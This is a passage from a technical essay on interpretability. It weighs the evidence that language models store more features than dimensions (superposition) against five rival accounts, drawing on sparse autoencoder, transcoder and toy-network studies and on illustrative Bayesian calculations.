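Superposition of sparse features implies that a good sparse dictionary exists, but training may not find it. Korznikov and colleagues built superposition into their artificial data, and three of their four SAE designs still found fewer than a tenth of the features. A poor result for SAEs would therefore be weak evidence against superposition.

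The advantage of SAEs over other methods depends on the test. SAEs reconstruct activations better than PCA does, even when both use the same number of bits. But ICA nearly matches SAEs at probing for broad concepts, and linear probes usually detect a labeled concept at least as well as SAEs do.

The third premise matters most, as Bayes' rule shows. Let $S$ be superposition, $R$ a rival account and $E$ the success of sparse dictionaries. Then

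$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid R)} \cdot \frac{P(S)}{P(R)}$$

If the first two premises were certain, $P(E \mid S)$ would be 1. Observing $E$ would then multiply the odds for superposition by 20 if its probability under the rival account were 5%, but by only 1.25 if that probability were 80%.

The success of SAEs does not by itself favor superposition, because at least five rival accounts predict some of what SAEs achieve, and a real model may fit several of them at once. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, breaks the superposition hypothesis into three claims: activations are combinations of features, few features are active at a time, and features outnumber dimensions. If only the first two were true of a model, a sparse dictionary could still beat PCA.

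### No more features than dimensions

The simplest rival keeps the sum of feature directions but limits their number:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i d_i, \qquad m \le n$$

On this account, neurons are polysemantic because the directions do not run along the neuron axes, and SAEs succeed because few features are active on each token. The best evidence for it is that ICA and SAEs perform about equally well on broad concepts. Cunningham and colleagues also found that dictionaries with half as many latents as dimensions were about as readable as larger ones, which fits this account.

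The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses three explanations for polysemantic neurons: a rotated basis, redundancy left by training noise, and a shortage of dimensions. Nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. Coherent patterns in a neuron's top-activating examples don't settle the question either, because Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), cited in the survey, found such patterns about as often for random directions as for trained neurons.

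Token embeddings already exceed this limit (see the section on random baselines), so the open question is whether training packs additional features into the later layers.

### Features that fill several dimensions

A feature might need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls such a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into two parts that vary independently, or two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be reducible in the first way. Breeds of dog could be reducible in the second way, because a text about one breed usually does not mention another.

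The second condition is measured by searching for a projection, plus a constant, that puts as many points as possible near zero, meaning within a tenth of the projection's typical size. For the earlier example of three mutually exclusive features 120 degrees apart, one projection puts two thirds of the points at zero. On an evenly filled circle, the best projection puts only about 22% of the points near zero.

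Engels and colleagues used SAEs to look for irreducible features. They grouped latents with similar write directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In some of these reconstructions from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around a circle.

They also tested whether models use these circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. On the token for the starting day, the researchers replaced the position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the models' predictions almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 has the circles too, even though it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday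 questions correctly.

Curved features are compatible with superposition. Engels and colleagues propose a version of the hypothesis in which a layer stores many more low-dimensional features than it has dimensions, each in its own nearly perpendicular subspace. But curved features make the number of latents weak evidence for superposition. Suppose a layer with 2,304 dimensions stores only 1,000 circles. These fit in 2,000 dimensions, so there is no superposition. An SAE that covers each circle with 12 latents would still have 12,000 readable latents.

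These latents could even pass a test of seed stability. Neighboring latents on a circle would be 30 degrees apart, so each latent in one run would be within 15 degrees of a latent in the other, a cosine of about 0.97 or more. Finding more stable latents than dimensions therefore doesn't prove superposition. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that only the whole group of latents covering a curve carries the curve's geometry, which also suggests that single latents are the wrong thing to count.

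Nobody knows how common multidimensional features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and they are unsure whether their method missed some or few exist. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers indirect evidence from SAEs trained with 96 random seeds. Latents that changed from run to run were concentrated in a subspace that stayed largely the same, as we would expect if each run divided the same multidimensional features differently. But the effective size of that subspace was about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for stable latents, so we can infer little from it about which features are there.

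### Dense features

SAEs assume that few features are active at once, but some of what a model stores may be present on most tokens. Many SAEs have dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these are artifacts of training. They removed the subspace that the dense latents span from layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, and a new SAE trained on the rest had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense signal seems to come from the activations rather than from SAE training.

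Dense latents also inflate feature counts. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens form pairs with nearly opposite directions, so the SAE uses two latents to represent one line in activation space.

Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, some promote words that begin with a particular letter, and some affect how uncertain the model's next prediction is. Others seem to change their meaning with the text. When the researchers steered the model along a pair of these latents, the output moved towards the topic that the pair had tracked in that text. A judge model classified 2 to 5% of cases as unclear when it compared the outputs with examples from the same text, and 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts. These directions may therefore lack the single fixed meaning that the simplest account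 of features assumes.

The known dense latents span few dimensions. Layer 25 has 21 dense latents that promote particular letters, and these make up 20% of the layer's dense latents, so it has about 105 in total. If they all came in opposite pairs, they would span about 50 of the layer's 2,304 dimensions.

But an SAE may also leave out dense information altogether. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an activation that combines a simple cue in one direction with a complex pattern spread over many others. When the dictionary directions are perpendicular, the L1 penalty shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller than that to zero. If the cue and the pattern both have strength 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the cue keeps 90% of its strength. A pattern spread over 100 directions has coordinates with a typical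 size of 0.1 and keeps about 15% of its squared length. Over 900 directions, it keeps 0.04%. The dictionary contains every direction needed, so the penalty alone causes the loss.

Ma and colleagues selected latents that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the words these latents respond to into ordinary text activated between 45% and 90% of them. Simple cues are easy to describe, so an SAE may look readable partly because it captures simple cues and drops the rest. This explanation of readability does not depend on how many features the model has.

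### Neurons, and structure from the text

The fourth rival account is that an MLP's features are its neurons, or the positive and negative halves of its neurons. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiments, the share of neurons with a matching transcoder latent rose from 78% to 93% as the dictionary grew from 32,000 to 256,000 latents, then stopped rising. This fits the idea that neurons are real parts for a dictionary to find. They also looked at latents that track the model's position in a line of text, which help it predict line breaks. Seven of the eight clear examples followed a single neuron's response.

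However, a matching latent typically fires only about a third as often as its neuron. The latent may be responding to only one of several things that activate the neuron, in which case the neuron represents more than one feature.

The fifth rival account is that the structure comes from the text and would survive in almost any network, as Heap and colleagues' results on random models suggest. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found such structure without using a language model. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text. PCA on the columns for the twelve months arranged them in a circle in calendar order, because neighboring months tend to appear together. A circle of months in a language model may therefore repeat a pattern in the text.

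Networks can also form circles without correlations in the data that would produce them. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on two tasks whose inputs had no such correlations: modular addition, and judging the direction from one US city to another. The first network still formed circles and the second a map. Keeping only the map coordinates of the cities lowered accuracy on the second task from 98% to 93%, while removing only those coordinates lowered it to 22%. The researchers suggest checking whether the geometry matches which items occur together in the data. If it doesn't, the network probably learned it for the task. Both explanations can also be true, since Mistral and Llama use their circles whether or not correlations in the text produced them.

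Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the text account. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on two models that turn texts into vectors, using five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched across pairs of SAEs trained on different collections, while for principal components the match rate was mostly 0% and never above 15%. If latents only mirrored their own training text, fewer should have matched. But the collections share common words and subjects, so the same experiment on an untrained model would be a useful control.

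### Six outcomes that could tell the accounts apart

The table lists the results we would expect under each account. "Stable" means a component reappears after retraining. The result that would vanish in an untrained model is the sparse dictionary's good score. An outcome can distinguish superposition from another account only if the two have different entries for it.

| Outcome | Superposition | At most $n$ features | Multidimensional features | Dense features | Neurons | Text |
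|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA or ICA ties with an SAE at equal description length | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely among neurons, unlikely in the residual stream | Unlikely |
| Random baselines tie with trained SAEs | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Stable components outnumber dimensions by more than two to one | Likely | Unlikely | Either | Unlikely | Likely in the residual stream | Likely |
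| The number of stable components stops growing with dictionary size | Likely, above $n$ | Likely, at $2n$ or below | Unlikely | Likely, well below $n$ | Likely, near the number of neurons | Either |
| Live weight components exceed matrix rank | Either | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely for an MLP's input weights | Unlikely |
| The result vanishes in an untrained model | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Either | Unlikely |

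Comparing an SAE with random baselines can distinguish superposition only from dense features. If the baselines match the SAE on every good measure, no directions are special. If they do worse, special directions exist, but there could be fewer of them than dimensions. Similarly, comparing with an untrained model mainly tests the text account. The third outcome requires a ratio of two to one because an SAE may use two latents for one direction, one for each sign.

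A tie with PCA is less decisive than it looks, because it could occur even in a model with more features than dimensions. Correlated features can share a subspace with fewer dimensions than there are features, and PCA would find that subspace. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. In one of their networks, the directions for the twelve months all overlapped, yet a linear decoder could read the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Elhage and colleagues had already found that correlated features in toy networks collapse onto their principal component when there are too few dimensions to represent them separately.

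The existing evidence covers the table unevenly:

- **Ties with PCA or ICA:** SAEs beat PCA at equal description length on the variance outside PC1, but the ICA studies above tested probing and not reconstruction.
- **Random baselines:** The soft-frozen decoder tied on one test and lost on others, so a general tie has not occurred.
- **Growth with dictionary size:** TopK transcoders on Gemma 3 4B came close to levelling off at about 22,000 stable latents. Parameter decomposition levelled off as well, but its count included components that change between runs.
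- **Weight components:** Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer live subcomponents than the highest possible rank in every matrix of layer 1. That is evidence against the neuron account as well as against superposition, though only for a small model and an imperfect decomposition.
- **Untrained models:** Readability scores survived in Heap and colleagues' random models, but the spread of latents over many different tokens did not.

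Peng, Kleinberg and Garg predict that if activations are sparse sums of definite features, a larger SAE should keep the common features that a smaller one found and add rarer ones. In their experiments, about 70% of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes, though some broad latents disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and returned in the largest ones. The result supports a definite set of features, but not the claim that they outnumber the dimensions, because 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents and activation vectors usually have thousands of dimensions.

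They also prove that such a set of features is unique in a certain sense. If a dictionary rebuilds every activation exactly with at most $K$ active features, no other dictionary can do so with fewer, and a smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least $2K$ active features. The proof requires that every combination of $K$ features occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths. The earlier example of shapes and colors doesn't meet this condition, because two shapes never occur together and all strengths equal 1. Latents such as "red triangle" can therefore give a sparser description.

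### More features than neurons, or more than dimensions

Superposition in an MLP could mean having more features than neurons or more features than residual stream dimensions. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons in each MLP and 2,560 dimensions in its residual stream. The smaller number fits the initialization that Shabalin and Piotrowski describe, which gives each read direction a length of $\sqrt{2560/262144} \approx 0.1$.

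The largest TopK transcoder has roughly 22,000 stable latents, 8.6 times the width of the stream. Even if every latent shared its line with one of opposite sign, there would be 11,000 lines, or 4.3 per dimension. But the latents outnumber the 20,480 sign-split neurons by only 7%. So their count is clearly larger than the width of the stream, but not clearly larger than the number of neurons.

Splitting neurons by sign complicates the second comparison. If a neuron's positive and negative activations have unrelated meanings, the neuron stores two features in one dimension, as Elhage and colleagues' toy network does with its opposite pairs. The neuron account would then involve a mild kind of superposition.

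We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much the counts should change our confidence in four accounts of this MLP: its features outnumber its sign-split neurons, its features are those neurons, the residual stream holds at most 2,560 features, or the stable latents reflect regularities in the text. Each account starts at 25%. The evidence is that there are more than twice as many stable latents as residual stream dimensions, and that the JumpReLU transcoder had at least 54,000 stable latents that matched no neuron. The table's probabilities for this evidence under each account are guesses, chosen only to illustrate the method.

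| Account | Probability of first result | Updated | Probability of second result | Updated again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More features than neurons | 0.70 | 31% | 0.50 | 47% |
| Neurons are the features | 0.90 | 40% | 0.10 | 12% |
| At most 2,560 features | 0.05 | 2% | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| Regularities in the text | 0.60 | 27% | 0.50 | 40% |

The first result nearly eliminates the third account, but it raises the probability of the first account only from 25% to 31%. It is stronger evidence for superposition in the stream, which the first two accounts both imply, provided that the neurons do not mostly write the same few features. The combined probability of those two accounts rises from 50% to 71%. The second result shifts probability from the neuron account to the first and last accounts, but it doesn't help to choose between those two because it is equally likely under both.

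Training the same transcoder on Gemma with random weights could distinguish the first account from the last. If most of the stable latents disappeared, and this outcome had a probability of 90% under the first account and 10% under the last, the odds of the first over the last would rise from about 1.2 to about 10.

The percentages depend on the guesses, but the second result probably deserves less weight than the table gives it. In the Jacobian test described earlier, latents that match no neuron contributed almost nothing. Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that dictionary learning can resolve superposition among neurons within a layer, and they are unsure whether the model represents the additional concepts that transcoders find.

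### Evidence that uses no sparse autoencoder

Evidence that does not come from a trained dictionary avoids the circularity described in the first section. The earliest example is the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls it a model organism "designed to encourage superposition".

Prieto and colleagues came closer to real conditions by training a similar network on their Wikipedia word data. The network had to compress 10,000 words into 800 dimensions and reconstruct them. With an $R^2$ of 0.5 as the cutoff, 522 words could be read linearly and another 4,073 only nonlinearly. The total of 4,595 words exceeds the number of dimensions, so ordinary text has enough sparsity and correlation for superposition to work. But the network was trained only to reproduce the words, whereas a language model can ignore words that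 don't help it predict the next one.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that when few features are active, a layer can store exponentially many features relative to its neurons and still let the next layer read them linearly. Shi and colleagues explain that this requires the width to grow nearly with the square of the number of active features. If Gemma 2 2B had 160 active features per token, like some of the SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, it would need a width of around $160^2 = 25{,}600$, ignoring constants and logarithms, but its actual width is 2,304. The rule covers every possible combination of features, though, and typical combinations interfere less than the worst ones.

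Evidence for superposition can also come from the performance of language models. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/n$, so if a model stores all its features with overlap, the loss from interference should halve when the width doubles. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) report in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that four families of open models match this prediction.

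A model without superposition could also produce a power law. Suppose it stores only the $n$ most common features, and the frequency of the $i$-th feature is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. The frequency it misses is about

$$\sum_{i>n} i^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{n^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha - 1}$$

which is also proportional to $1/n$ when $\alpha = 2$. The rival explanation needs that particular exponent, whereas Liu and colleagues find that strong superposition gives $1/n$ for a wide range of frequencies. That favors superposition. Word frequencies have an exponent close to 1, so the rival would also need features other than words. But the four families learned from similar text, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than four independent tests would be.

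Shi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the comparison with real models treats tokens as the features and examines only the final step, which converts activations into predictions for each token. That step has more tokens than dimensions by design. Researchers may learn a good deal from the match about how models fit their vocabulary into a limited width, but it does not measure the intermediate layers, where most SAEs are trained.

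The survey also describes a case where apparent evidence for superposition disappeared. In the toy model of compressed computation from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. The network did better than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the task's design mixed the inputs slightly, and that the network lost its advantage when they removed the mixing.

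Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the unmixed task. With squared error, the network handled half the inputs and dropped the others. With error raised to the fourth power, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it spread each input over 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one input's activity pattern onto another input's neurons, the output changed to match. This is good evidence of computation in superposition, but the result depended on the loss function, and language models train on a different one.

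Work on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause large errors, is only partly independent of SAEs. In one set of small networks that Shi and colleagues discuss, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded once the network had a dimension for every class. For larger networks, however, two of the studies they cite use SAEs to estimate superposition. One found signs of less superposition in more robust models, and the other found that the estimated number of features could rise with robustness.

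A more direct test would count the concepts that can be read from a layer. Suppose that many concepts vary independently, and let $R_i^2$ be the share of the variance of concept $i$ that a linear reader recovers. However the layer stores them,

$$\sum_i R_i^2 \le n$$

A reader with a threshold can exceed this limit if the features are sparse. If two features lie at opposite ends of a single dimension, so that $x = a_1 - a_2$, the best linear reader recovers half the variance of each, for a total of 1. A ReLU recovers $a_1$ exactly whenever $a_2$ is zero, so the total approaches 2 as the features become rarer. If simple threshold readers recovered a total of well over $n$ from a language model's layer, that would show, without a dictionary, that the layer stores more features than dimensions. Testing this on Gemma 2 2B would take more than 2,304 independent labeled concepts, about 20 times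 the 113 tasks in sae-probes.
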